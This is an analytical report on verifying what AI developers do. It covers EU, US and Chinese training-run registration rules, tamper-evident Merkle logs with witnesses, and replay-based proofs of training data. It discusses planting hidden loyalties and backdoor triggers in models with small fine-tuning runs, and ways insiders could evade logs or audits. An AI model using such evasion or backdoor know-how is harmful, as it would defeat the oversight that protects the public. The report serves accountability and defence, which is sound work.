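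Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, companies submit the notification through a confidential channel. It must contain the estimate, to two significant figures, and the method behind it. The guidelines do not require a site, a responsible officer or a commitment to a plan. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of the most advanced models, subject to trade secret protection, but no such list appears to be public yet.

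The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed other parts of the Act but did not change the enforcement date (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

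The EU, in effect, registers models rather than training runs. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main pre-training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Once a developer has notified the Commission of a model, it could probably train that model much further without notifying the Commission again.

Internal use is the most contested point. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development "before they are placed on the market". Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, calls this a structural gap. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, replies that companies can't assume models they keep in-house are outside the Act's scope. She points to the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, where OpenAI found that an "internal-only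 research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

Both sides can find support in the official texts. Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, exempts some purely internal uses but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Commission also counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. That might well cover a model that writes most of the code for a company's public products, but a model that only advises the chief executive on strategy is a harder case. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question authoritatively.

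California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU figure, and counts later retraining towards the total. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), developers must publish a report on their website before making a new model available to third parties. Models that are never made available to third parties don't require a report. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and, for the largest developers, its catastrophic risks.

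The largest developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries cover unreleased models, but they describe risks and don't list training runs. The California Legislature exempted these assessments from the state's public records law.

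New York's RAISE Act is law but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It uses the same $10^{26}$ threshold. Large developers will have to file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers the company's identity, contact details and ownership, as described in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. It does not register individual training runs, so one filing could precede any number of them. Reports of serious safety incidents must state whether internal use was involved, so the regulator might first learn of an unreleased model from an incident report.

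**China.** Since August 2023, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have required companies whose public AI services could shape opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice this filing duty works much like a licence, because officials expect companies to complete the process before launch. The administration publishes lists of services that have completed it. The measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a secret internal training run.

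**The former US federal rule.** President Biden's October 2023 Executive Order 14110 came closer to run registration than any of these state laws. It told the Commerce Department to require companies to report, on an ongoing basis, current and planned training runs above $10^{26}$ operations, including models they did not plan to release. The reports also had to cover the security of the training, who owned and held the weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and total capacity, which would have given the government an independent figure to compare with the declared runs. The reports went to the government and were not public. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

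| Rule | What the developer reports | When | To whom | Is internal use covered? | Can an outsider read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Estimated computing and method | Within two weeks of knowing the model will pass $10^{25}$ | European Commission | Disputed for models that are never released | No |
| California SB 53 | Report on each new model; summaries of internal-use risks | Before release; about every three months | The public; Office of Emergency Services | Only through the risk summaries | The report, but not the summaries |
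| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Company identity and ownership | Before developing, deploying or operating a model in the state | Department of Financial Services | Development counts, but there is no entry for each run | There is no run entry to read |
| China's Interim Measures | Service, algorithm and security assessment | In practice, before public launch | Cyberspace Administration | No | A list of services |
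| US Order 14110 (revoked) | Current and planned training, security, test results; large clusters | Ongoing | Commerce Department | Yes | No |

### Testing the secret-run allegation

Suppose an employee tells the AI Office that her company used 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 60 days to train a model that it never declared. She could use the secure whistleblower tool described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An H100 has a peak speed of about $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. If the run achieved 40% of that, the hardware formula gives about $4.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations. At 10%, the total would still be slightly above $10^{25}$. The number of chips and the number of days are therefore enough to put the alleged run over the EU threshold, though not over the American ones.

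The AI Office can search its notifications in a few hours. If it finds one that fits, the charge of secrecy is in serious doubt, and the employee may not have known about a confidential filing. If it finds none, the run was undeclared if it happened, but the search can't establish that it happened. The office would find no entry whether the company had hidden the run or there had been no run, so the result barely changes the odds between the two.

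To learn more than the register contains, the office can demand documents. A company that refuses or answers inaccurately risks a fine for that alone. This is much slower than a search. Three months after the first formal requests, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to press coverage summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Compute accounting would be a stronger check.

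Compulsory registration affects the law more than the evidence. If developers have no duty to declare training runs, an employee who proves that a secret run took place has proved only that her employer kept a commercial secret. She would also have to show that the run was dangerous, or that the company had lied about it to someone entitled to the truth. Under a duty to declare, she needs to show only that a run above the threshold took place and that the rule covered it. The authority can confirm from its own files that the run was not registered. Failing to declare it is itself an offence, so "we don't comment on research" is no longer an adequate answer.

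How much this matters depends on the size of the penalty. Under the EU Act, the fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. A company of that size could treat New York's fines as a running cost.

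In the EU, the employee might find it hardest to show that the rule covered the run. The company could reply that the model was a research prototype it never meant to release, or that the 60 days were further training of a model it had already notified. Either reply would shift the dispute from chips to a long argument about definitions. A rule that applied to every run above the threshold, whatever its purpose, would rule out both replies. The case for such a rule is getting stronger because companies are expected to use their most advanced systems internally first, and to use some of those systems only internally (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, 2025).

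Registration helps an innocent developer less. The developer can show that it registered every run it acknowledges, but this doesn't disprove the employee's claim that there was another run.

### Small runs, false entries and spies

Critics of thresholds point out that some of the most worrying training uses very little computation. Lamerton and Roger planted a secret loyalty in a model with about 60,000 conversations. If each had 1,000 tokens and the model had 400 billion parameters, the fine-tuning would take about $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ operations, roughly 1/70,000 of the EU threshold. A separate EU rule covers companies that modify someone else's model, but it normally applies only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.

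Lowering the threshold far enough to catch this would overwhelm the authority with entries. It would be better to attach a duty to the model instead of the size of the run. Once a model is on the register, the developer would commit to a hash of every later stage, however small, that changes the deployed weights. Each commitment would take very little work. A developer could still leave a stage out, but doing so would be a breach. For new models that are small but capable, the Commission can already adjust the threshold or designate a model below it as a systemic risk.

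The objection that developers write their own entries is harder to answer. Uuk summarises an open letter of November 2026 to EU leaders, which criticises the Act for resting its most demanding obligations on self-declarations and calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing. Defenders of registration can reply that even a false entry is useful, because it commits the developer to one account, signed by a named person on a known date, before anyone knows what evidence will turn up. An officer who has to sign may also refuse, or ask questions that the executives would prefer to avoid. This reply is sound, but it depends on a real chance that an insider, or someone able to measure computing independently, will expose a false entry.

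Finally, a register could help spies. A foreign intelligence service that obtained a complete one would learn where each company keeps its most valuable weights and when the training will finish. The basic EU notification reveals little because it needs to contain only a rounded number and a method. But the Commission strongly advises a developer that contests its classification to add details that would be very valuable to competitors, such as the model's architecture, parameter count and data preparation methods.

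Most of this danger comes from storing more than the register needs. The developer can keep the plan, since the authority holds its hash. The authority could keep site addresses in a separate, more secure file and publish only the company's name, an entry number, a broad size band and the hash. An employee could then see whether her company had declared any run of roughly the right size, which she can't do under the EU's confidential system. The site file would still be worth stealing, although the buildings and power demand of a data centre large enough for these runs already make it difficult to hide.

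## Tamper-evident logs

Evidence about the internal-misuse allegation would be in usage logs, the records that servers keep of who did what and when. A register of training runs would do little to help check the allegation, because an executive can misuse a finished model without training anything. Most companies have plenty of usage logs, but an administrator can usually delete a line from one, and an executive can usually tell the administrator to do it.

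A tamper-evident log lets anyone who checks it notice whether entries have been altered or deleted. A tamper-proof log, which nobody could alter, is too much to expect when the records are on the accused company's own machines. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach call it impractical to stop a dishonest operator from destroying or changing records in its custody, so they aim for tamper evidence instead. Their design assumes that the party running the log is completely untrusted, which suits a dispute in which the chief executive is the suspect.

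### From a chain to a tree

Suppose the company's internal AI service writes one log entry per session. The simplest protection is a hash chain, where each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

$$c_n = H(\text{entry}_n,\, c_{n-1}).$$

If someone changes entry 40, $c_{40}$ changes, and so does every later hash. But a person who controls the whole file can quickly recompute those hashes, and the altered log will look valid. The change is detectable only if someone else already holds one of the original hashes from $c_{40}$ onward. Once an outsider has a copy of $c_{100}$, any change to the first 100 entries will cause a mismatch with that copy.

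Hash chains are slow to check because the company has to supply everything between the entry in question and the hash held outside the company. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach report that this can take up to 800 MB of data, compared with 3 KB for their tree-based design.

Their design is a Merkle tree that grows as entries arrive. With seven sessions, whose hashes are $h_1$ to $h_7$, the root is

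$$\text{root}_7 = H(h_{1234},\, h_{567}), \quad h_{1234} = H(h_{12}, h_{34}), \quad h_{567} = H(h_{56}, h_7).$$

The company signs a short statement, called the signed tree head, that gives the root, the number of entries and the time. An outsider needs to store only this statement.

An inclusion proof shows that a given entry is in the log. It works like the earlier check on the refusals file. For session 4, the company supplies $h_3$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{567}$. A log of a billion entries needs about 30 hashes per proof, since $2^{30}$ is slightly more than a billion. At 32 bytes each, 30 hashes take up 960 bytes.

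A consistency proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Say the verifier kept the tree head from when the log had three entries, with $\text{root}_3 = H(h_{12}, h_3)$. The company supplies $h_3$, $h_4$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{567}$, and the verifier checks two equations:

$$H(h_{12}, h_3) = \text{root}_3, \qquad H\big(H(h_{12}, H(h_3, h_4)),\, h_{567}\big) = \text{root}_7.$$

The same $h_{12}$ and $h_3$ go into both, so the verifier learns, without reading any sessions, that the first three must be identical in the two logs. The example comes from Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, whose formula limits a consistency proof for a billion entries to 31 hashes.

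### Different logs for different people

These proofs don't rule out what engineers call a split view, in which the company could keep a full log for its own security team and a second log, without the executive's sessions, for the regulator. Both logs would pass every consistency check, because entries would only ever be added to each one and the regulator would compare the second log only with earlier versions of itself.

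The web's experience with certificates is the best guide to preventing it. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to the bank's site. A careless or hacked authority could give a criminal a certificate for the same site. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit certificates to public logs, which return signed receipts, and browsers reject certificates that lack enough receipts. The bank can watch the logs for certificates it never asked for. According to Feisty Duck, five organisations run most of these logs, many of which hold more than two billion certificates.

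Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator could show different people inconsistent versions of the log, but their specification doesn't define a remedy. Engineers have since developed one called a witness, an outside service that stores the latest tree head it has signed for each log. When a log grows, its operator sends the witness the new head and a consistency proof. The witness signs the new head only if the new log extends the old one. Verifiers ignore any head that has too few witness signatures.

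The worked example in Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* requires signatures from two of three witnesses. Any two pairs share at least one witness, so the operator can get two conflicting logs signed only if a witness breaks the rules. Collecting the signatures adds less than a second. With a looser rule of three out of ten, two groups of signers might not overlap. Valsorda points out that people reading the log would then need signatures from at least eight of the ten.

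A company that managed to show two audiences different versions of its log would have to keep those audiences from ever comparing what they saw, because no consistency proof can reconcile the versions. For this reason, IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft for a related system, calls such a fork permanent and easily detectable.

Witnesses see only hashes, the number of entries and the timing, so they suit a secretive company but can't judge whether the entries are true. The witness network is also young. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 purpose-built witness devices held by trusted custodians, but a single team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them. A dispute about a powerful AI company would require several witness operators with no ties to each other or to the company.

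Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 log failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In six cases, a log issued a receipt for a certificate but never added the certificate. Ayer traces only one failure to a security compromise and two to cosmic rays. One log became unusable in 2021 after a single bit flipped, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) explains that web users were unaffected, and certificate authorities routinely submit each certificate to several logs.

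A company with only one internal log would have no such backup. Worse, it could plausibly blame a hardware fault for a mismatch caused by tampering. Keeping the same entries in two logs on separate machines would make that excuse much harder to believe.

### What an entry about internal use should record

To settle the internal-misuse allegation, an entry would need at least the following fields.

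| Field | What the log records | Use in the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| User | The person who sent the request, and anyone they were acting for | Connects the session to an executive |
| Model version | Hashes of the weights and the system prompt | Identifies the model |
| Safeguards | Each filter or refusal mechanism that was off | Shows whether the model was unrestricted |
| Time | Start and end of the session | Lets the verifier match it to the employee's account and to the rules of that date |
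| Approvals | Who allowed the access, for what purpose and until when | Shows whether the session went beyond its permission |
| Prompt and output | Commitments to both texts | Lets the verifier check the texts if the company has to open them |

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a single tamper-evident record that covers a model from the choice of training data to incidents after release. Software would write entries automatically when, for example, a fine-tuning job starts, a server saves a checkpoint or someone changes the settings of a live model. Every entry would use the same short format, including the time, the person or system responsible, and identifiers for the model and dataset.

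The log also records human decisions, which is its most useful feature for this allegation. Approvals record who authorised something, why and with what limits, and risk waivers record departures from the normal controls. Developers have good reasons to switch off a model's refusals, such as safety testing, so an unrestricted session isn't suspicious in itself. But if the only waiver covers weapons testing until 30 June, an executive's session on election strategy in July will stand out. The company should also log a hash of its usage policy whenever the policy changes, so that nobody can later dispute which rule applied.

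Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version of their system. An engineer can attach it to a common training program with a few lines of code, and on a live service it records hashes of requests and responses instead of the full text. It would need strengthening before anyone used it against a company's own leaders, because it stores records in a plain hash chain, which an insider could recompute or cut short. They say that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but this is true only if the auditor got the latest hash from another source. They suggest anchoring the log with outside services as an option, but this should be compulsory when the allegation is against the company's leaders. The prompt hashes also need random strings mixed in, as does any commitment to a short text.

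The company would keep the text of prompts and outputs in a separate encrypted store. If it loses the text, the commitment shows that a session took place but not what anyone asked. Valsorda notes the same weakness in his own system, where losing the original data looks just like refusing to hand it over. A regulator could treat missing text from an unrestricted session as a violation in itself.

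A verifier can find the relevant sessions without reading everyone's. Crosby and Wallach describe a searchable tree. Each branch could carry a count of the unrestricted sessions beneath it, and the hashes would cover the counts. If the root shows a count of three, the verifier follows the branches with non-zero counts to those three entries and leaves the rest closed. The verifier should also open a few random branches marked zero, in case the company deliberately miscounted.

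### An order to delete three entries

Suppose an executive holds three forbidden sessions on Tuesday afternoon, which the log records as entries 4,211 to 4,213. By evening the log has 5,000 entries, and at midnight the company sends the log's tree head to outside witnesses.

At 8 p.m. he orders an administrator to delete the entries. The administrator removes them, renumbers the later ones and rebuilds the tree. At midnight the witnesses receive a head for 4,997 entries that properly extends Monday's log. They sign it, and no later check of the log will reveal the deletion.

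If he gives the order on Wednesday morning, the witnesses already hold a head for 5,000 entries. The administrator has several options, all of them bad:

- If she deletes the entries and rebuilds the tree, no valid consistency proof links the new log to Tuesday's head, and the witnesses won't sign it.
- If she replaces them with three harmless entries, the count is right but the root is different, so the proof fails again.
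- If she deletes the contents but keeps the three hashes, the tree still adds up and the witnesses keep signing. When a verifier asks for entries 4,211 to 4,213, though, the company has nothing to show that matches.
- If she keeps the true log for the witnesses and gives the regulator a shorter one, the shorter one lacks witness signatures.

A verifier who compared the log with the witnessed head would find that something was wrong. If the three hashes were still there, the neighbouring entries would also show roughly when the missing sessions took place. That would be good evidence for an employee's claim that there were three sessions on Tuesday afternoon, though it wouldn't reveal what the executive asked.

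The employee would have a much stronger case if she had copied one of the entries along with its inclusion proof. The verifier could then hash the entry up to the witnessed root without the company's help. This would also show that she hadn't forged the entry, because she couldn't have invented one that fits a root the company had already signed.

The executive can delete an entry without being detected only until the next tree head is produced. Valsorda's server can produce one every second. At that pace, the executive would have to interfere before the session or almost as soon as it began.

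### Sessions that never reach the log

A careful executive who wants to hide how a model is used will have an engineer copy it to a machine where logging is off, rather than delete log entries. Crosby and Wallach expect insiders to try to avoid being logged, but their proofs cover an event only after someone has correctly entered it in the log.

*Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026), an early draft, goes too far in presenting inclusion and consistency proofs, along with numbered records, as a way to show that a log omits nothing. The proofs reveal that someone removed an entry after it was logged, but not that an event was never logged. Numbering reveals a gap only if an event gets its number before anyone can leave it out.

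The main remedy is to require logging before anything can run. Certificate authorities log their certificates because browsers would otherwise reject them. A developer could likewise set up its servers so that no training job starts and no model loads without a log receipt. The receipt should be a full inclusion proof with witness signatures, because a mere promise to add the entry later failed in six of Ayer's cases. A delay of under a second is negligible for a training job and tolerable at the start of a staff session. For a busy public chatbot, the developer could log requests in batches.

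Under this rule, work stops whenever the log is down. Ayer's count includes five outages that lasted several days, so a company would want an emergency bypass, which a dishonest executive would be tempted to misuse. The bypass should at least require two people and create an entry as soon as the log is working again.

The comparison with browsers is weak in one respect, because certificate authorities don't control the browsers that check their receipts, whereas an AI company owns the servers that do the checking. Its leaders could order staff to install altered software or move the weights to other machines. To rule this out, a verifier would need evidence from outside the log, such as entries signed by the chips or an independent count of the company's computing. Without that evidence, a verifier who found the sessions in the log could still confirm the internal-misuse allegation within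 hours, but finding none would refute it only for the machines that the receipt rule covers.

Secret tests could provide some assurance. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known-malicious samples to see whether a developer's data filters catch them. A verifier could similarly test the log by arranging a few unannounced sessions and later asking for their entries. This would catch careless logging but miss software that omits only sessions from the chief executive's account.

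Banerjee and Aarne also want more than one person to authorise the release of a model or a change to its training data. Before release, an independent person would check that the model being deployed matches the approved checkpoint, and the logs would record who approved the model, what tests it underwent and how it should behave. These rules should also apply to executives because, they note, executives can pass off unusual access as a business need.

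The same two-person rule should apply to switching off safeguards and to editing the logging software. The rule is weaker than it looks if both approvers report to the chief executive, but it still means that one more person knows about the change and could tell others.

### False entries

A tamper-evident log doesn't show whether its entries were true when they were recorded. Suppose an executive borrows a junior tester's account and falsely gives the purpose as "safety evaluation". The log will preserve that entry permanently, and every proof about it will be valid. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes checks that the log's operator is behaving correctly from the check that the entries are safe to rely on, and warns that people easily mistake some of these checks for all of them.

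Somebody who knows the facts has to read a log's entries to catch false ones. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an internet address used by the network company Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says the company learned of them through its vulnerability disclosure programme and a mailing list. The SANS Internet Storm Center noted that a bad certificate was in the transparency logs, where Cloudflare should have been able to find it.

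An AI company could have its staff check the log for false entries, as site owners do with certificate logs on the web. Each employee would automatically get a list of the sessions and approvals recorded under their name, so the junior tester would see an evaluation she never ran. Requiring each person to sign requests with a personal security key would also make it harder to use someone else's account.

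Another approach is to have someone other than the developer write the log entries. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a training platform that acts as a neutral observer. An engineer uploads a dataset, a model and settings, but can't run any code of their own. The platform trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a record that links them. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the record, and can compare the hash of a dataset or model with the one in the record.

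Producing the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds for training jobs that lasted between 13 and 231 seconds, regardless of the job's length. That is about 3% of the shortest job and less than 0.2% of the longest, which suggests that record-making adds little time to a long run. However, the measurements come from a single machine with one consumer graphics chip, and hashing takes longer as files grow, so they don't show how long record-making would take for a frontier training run.

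A bigger obstacle is that researchers cannot run custom code. The prototype supports only TensorFlow, one of several programming frameworks for AI, and only classification and prediction tasks on tables and images. Frontier researchers change their training code constantly and would not accept a fixed set of options. The prototype could allow custom code by running it inside sealed hardware, but Vandendriessche and colleagues left that for future work.

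They also list attacks that could still succeed. An intruder might break out of the isolated environment where training runs, or steal the platform's signing key. The platform would also accept a poisoned dataset if it were in the correct format. For the planted-loyalty allegation, the platform would reliably show which file of conversations went into a model, but someone would still have to read the file. Each record covers only one training job, and the prototype doesn't yet link records into a full history, so it couldn't rule out another round of fine-tuning on a different machine.

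Banerjee and Aarne's recommendations on data would make a false record harder to maintain. They ask developers to record the web address and collection time of pre-training data, the model that generated each synthetic example, and every filter or transformation applied. Write-once storage and copies in several places would protect the originals.

Suppose a file of synthetic conversations praising the chief executive carries the false label "customer service examples, generated by model M on 4 May". Model M's usage log should contain the matching sessions for that date. To hide the deception, the executive would have to falsify both records at the time, before knowing what an investigator would compare. Banerjee and Aarne go further and discuss saving snapshots at every training step, but acknowledge that this would probably create major storage bottlenecks.

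### Storage, privacy and deletion

An internal log takes little storage. If 10,000 employees each make 200 requests a day, and an entry takes a kilobyte, the log grows by 2 GB a day, or about 730 GB a year. In tests, Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, or 151 million a day. The full text of prompts and outputs would take more space, especially if the company also kept it for the public service.

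Certificate logs give an idea of the cost at a larger scale. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, handles 14 to 20 TB of log data a year and puts the annual cost at close to seven figures, according to MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency*. MerkleMap thinks that figure is far too high and calculates that storage alone should cost about $27,600. Even the higher figure would be small for a company that trains frontier models. Let's Encrypt has been moving to a newer log design and set 28 February 2026 as the date for shutting down its older logs (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*).

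The software also takes little work to write. Valsorda added a log, witnesses and privacy protection to his service in fewer than 500 lines of code. The main difficulty is reorganising work so that nobody can bypass the log. Banerjee and Aarne say that many of their measures slow staff down considerably, and that this keeps companies from adopting them.

Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. Kamimura gives six months as the minimum for the logs that the EU AI Act requires of high-risk AI systems. But employees may not speak up until they have left a company, and the earliest of Fina's certificates went unreported for about a year and a half. Several years would be safer for unrestricted sessions. Crosby and Wallach's search method would also help here, because it lets a company delete routine entries on an agreed schedule and prove that it deleted nothing else.

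EU privacy law lets people ask a company to erase their personal data, but removing an entry from an append-only log breaks the log. Kamimura suggests either putting only hashes in the log and keeping the data in a store where it can be deleted, or encrypting the data and later destroying the key. Hashing alone doesn't protect identifiers such as email addresses, since anyone can hash a list of likely addresses and look for matches. In Valsorda's design, the operator uses a secret key to replace each address with a value that no one else can compute, and stops giving out that value if the user asks for deletion.

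These methods protect customers' privacy, but an executive could use them just as easily to destroy evidence. A company should therefore log every deletion as a separate event, with the reason and two approvers. It should also suspend deletion for unrestricted sessions once someone makes an allegation. EU law allows this for data needed in legal claims.

Staff have reason to be wary of such a detailed record of their work. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs should not legitimise the surveillance of workers, and they want the logs to contain as little personal content as possible. They also want access to the logs to be auditable. That would discourage snooping, but it could expose a whistleblower. An employee who looked up the chief executive's sessions to confirm a suspicion would leave an entry under her own name, and she may decide not to look if management can read the access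 records.

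## Replaying recorded training

A tamper-evident log preserves whatever the developer writes in it, including lies. Suppose the developer records that a fine-tuning job used only 40,000 customer-service conversations. A verifier can test this claim by rerunning the job on those conversations from the recorded starting weights and comparing the result with the recorded final weights. Training is a calculation, so if the developer also used undisclosed conversations praising its chief executive, the two sets of weights should differ.

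To make this possible, the developer has to keep a training transcript: the data, code and settings of a run, along with the checkpoints. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed requiring one for each model that a company trains on large numbers of specialised AI chips. A transcript can support claims of increasing strength:

- Proof of learning establishes that the developer did at least as much computation as training the model would take. Its inventors wanted to settle ownership disputes, since someone who stole the finished weights would not have the record of how they developed.
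- Proof of training data establishes which data produced the weights. The amount of computation then follows from the amount of data.
- Proof of a training transcript establishes the settings as well, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.

The planted-loyalty allegation calls for at least proof of training data, because the employee claims that the developer's account leaves some data out.

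### A protocol built on cheap tests

A government that replayed every model's whole training run would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore proposes a protocol in which the verifier runs low-compute tests on every part of a training run and replays only a few parts.

1. The developer hashes each item in the dataset, joins the hashes end to end, adds a short number $r$ of its own choice, and hashes the result. This gives a seed, $s = H(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_a) \circ r)$, where $\circ$ means joining.
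2. Public random-number generators turn the seed into the model's initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter in one document changes both completely.
3. The developer sets aside the last items in that order as a validation set, which the model never trains on. It trains on the rest and saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. The stretch between two checkpoints is a segment.
4. The developer gives the verifier the transcript. The verifier recomputes the seed, the initial weights and the order, and checks that the last checkpoint is the model in dispute.
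5. For each segment, the verifier takes a random sample of the data, such as 1%, and tests whether the model had memorized it by the next checkpoint.
6. The verifier also looks for segments where the weights moved unusually far or the model's performance on the validation set jumped.
7. The verifier replays the suspicious segments, plus a few random ones, and checks that the weights come out close to the recorded ones.

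The seed makes it hard to invent a false history for an existing model. Without it, a developer could choose initial weights close to the final ones, or craft documents that push the weights in a convenient direction. Because of the seed, the developer doesn't know what the weights will be when the model reaches a given document, and any edit to that document reshuffles all the training data.

Step 5 works because a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. Let $L(d, W)$ be the loss of a model with weights $W$ on document $d$, a number that is lower when the model predicts the document better. Memorization is the average loss on the validation set $V$ minus the loss on $d$:

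$$M(d, W) = \operatorname*{mean}_{d' \in V} L(d', W) - L(d, W).$$

If validation documents have an average loss of 3.2 and $d$ has a loss of 2.9, then $M = 0.3$. The verifier computes how much $M$ rises from the checkpoint before a segment to the checkpoint after it. $M$ rises more for data that the developer used in that segment than for other text, and then gradually declines.

The same measurement can help detect whether a developer skipped data it claims to have used. The verifier first finds the rise in memorization that 10% of validation documents fall below. The model never trained on these documents, so if the developer also skipped all of a segment's data, about 10% of the segment's documents should fall below the same threshold. If only 2% do, the developer skipped at most about 2/10, or 20%, of the segment. A high upper limit doesn't prove that data is missing, but it is a reason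 to replay the segment.

### What the GPT-2 experiments found

Choi and colleagues tested the protocol on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They simulated a developer that secretly skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data. Using 1% of the data, the test consistently distinguished these segments from segments trained on all their data, even when only 5% had been skipped.

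It also exposed cruder forgeries. When they spliced two training runs together, the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data from before the splice. Checkpoints they made by averaging two real ones lacked the usual memorization pattern.

The tests that don't involve replay take about 1.3% of the original training computation. The verifier measures losses on four samples, each 1% of the size of the training data, and measuring a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text, so the total is $4 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.3\%$. In this experiment, replaying one of the 18 segments would add another 5.6%.

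GPT-2 is very small by current standards, but the effect was clearer in a model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 70 million. The effect was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. This is a problem for the planted-loyalty case, because a developer would probably add the loyalty late.

### Additions too small to notice

Added data is much harder to detect than missing data. Choi and colleagues trained one segment on 50% more web text than they declared, and in another test added 5% computer code. The memorization test missed both, because a verifier can't measure memorization of documents it doesn't know about. But the additions moved the weights further than in neighbouring segments, so the verifier would have replayed the segment.

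Planting a loyalty might take far less data. If each were 1,000 tokens long, the 250 documents that planted a hidden trigger in the Anthropic experiment would total 250,000 tokens, or about 0.05% of one segment of the GPT-2 run. This is a hundredth of the smallest addition Choi and colleagues tried, and it would almost certainly be undetectable against the normal variation between segments.

A loyalty to a person is more complicated than a simple trigger. Lamerton and Roger used about 60,000 conversations to train one, but many were near misses, so a cruder loyalty might take fewer. Either way, the low-compute tests can't rule out that a developer trained in such a loyalty. Choi and colleagues say that their method can't yet detect small additions of data or inserted backdoors, and that a developer might disguise a change by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it declared.

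If an employee gave the verifier a copy of the secret file, the verifier would know which documents to test, which would remove the main obstacle. It could then compare how well the released model predicts the leaked conversations with how well it predicts new ones on the same subject and in the same style. If the model does much better on the leaked ones, it was probably trained on them. This test requires no replay and could take less than a day. The GPT-2 experiments don't cover this use, and later training might weaken the signal, so a negative result would be weaker evidence than a positive one.

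The protocol also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a program or another model scores them. The training data don't exist until the run is under way, so nobody can compute a seed from them beforehand. This is a serious gap, because a developer could make the model loyal to the chief executive by rewarding answers that favour them. Replay itself can still work if the verifier can reproduce the model's answers as well as the changes to its weights.

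### Why identical runs diverge

Choi and colleagues had to settle for weights that come out "close" because two honest runs with the same data and settings usually end with different weights. The cause is rounding. Computers store the numbers in a model with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of additions affects the total. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give a simple example in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504:

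$$(65504 - 65504) + 1 = 1, \qquad 65504 + (-65504 + 1) = 0.$$

In the second sum, the format can't represent −65,503, so the computer rounds it back to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

A GPU, the type of chip that trains most large models, splits a long sum among thousands of processing units. The order in which it combines their results can depend on which unit finishes first, how many chips share the work, and which version of a routine the software uses. Different chips also round differently inside their circuits. Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two lists of four numbers on two Nvidia chips and got 0 on the L40S and 0.0020 on the A100.

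These differences feed into later steps and accumulate. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that 1,000 training runs of a small network on the same data produced 1,000 different sets of weights.

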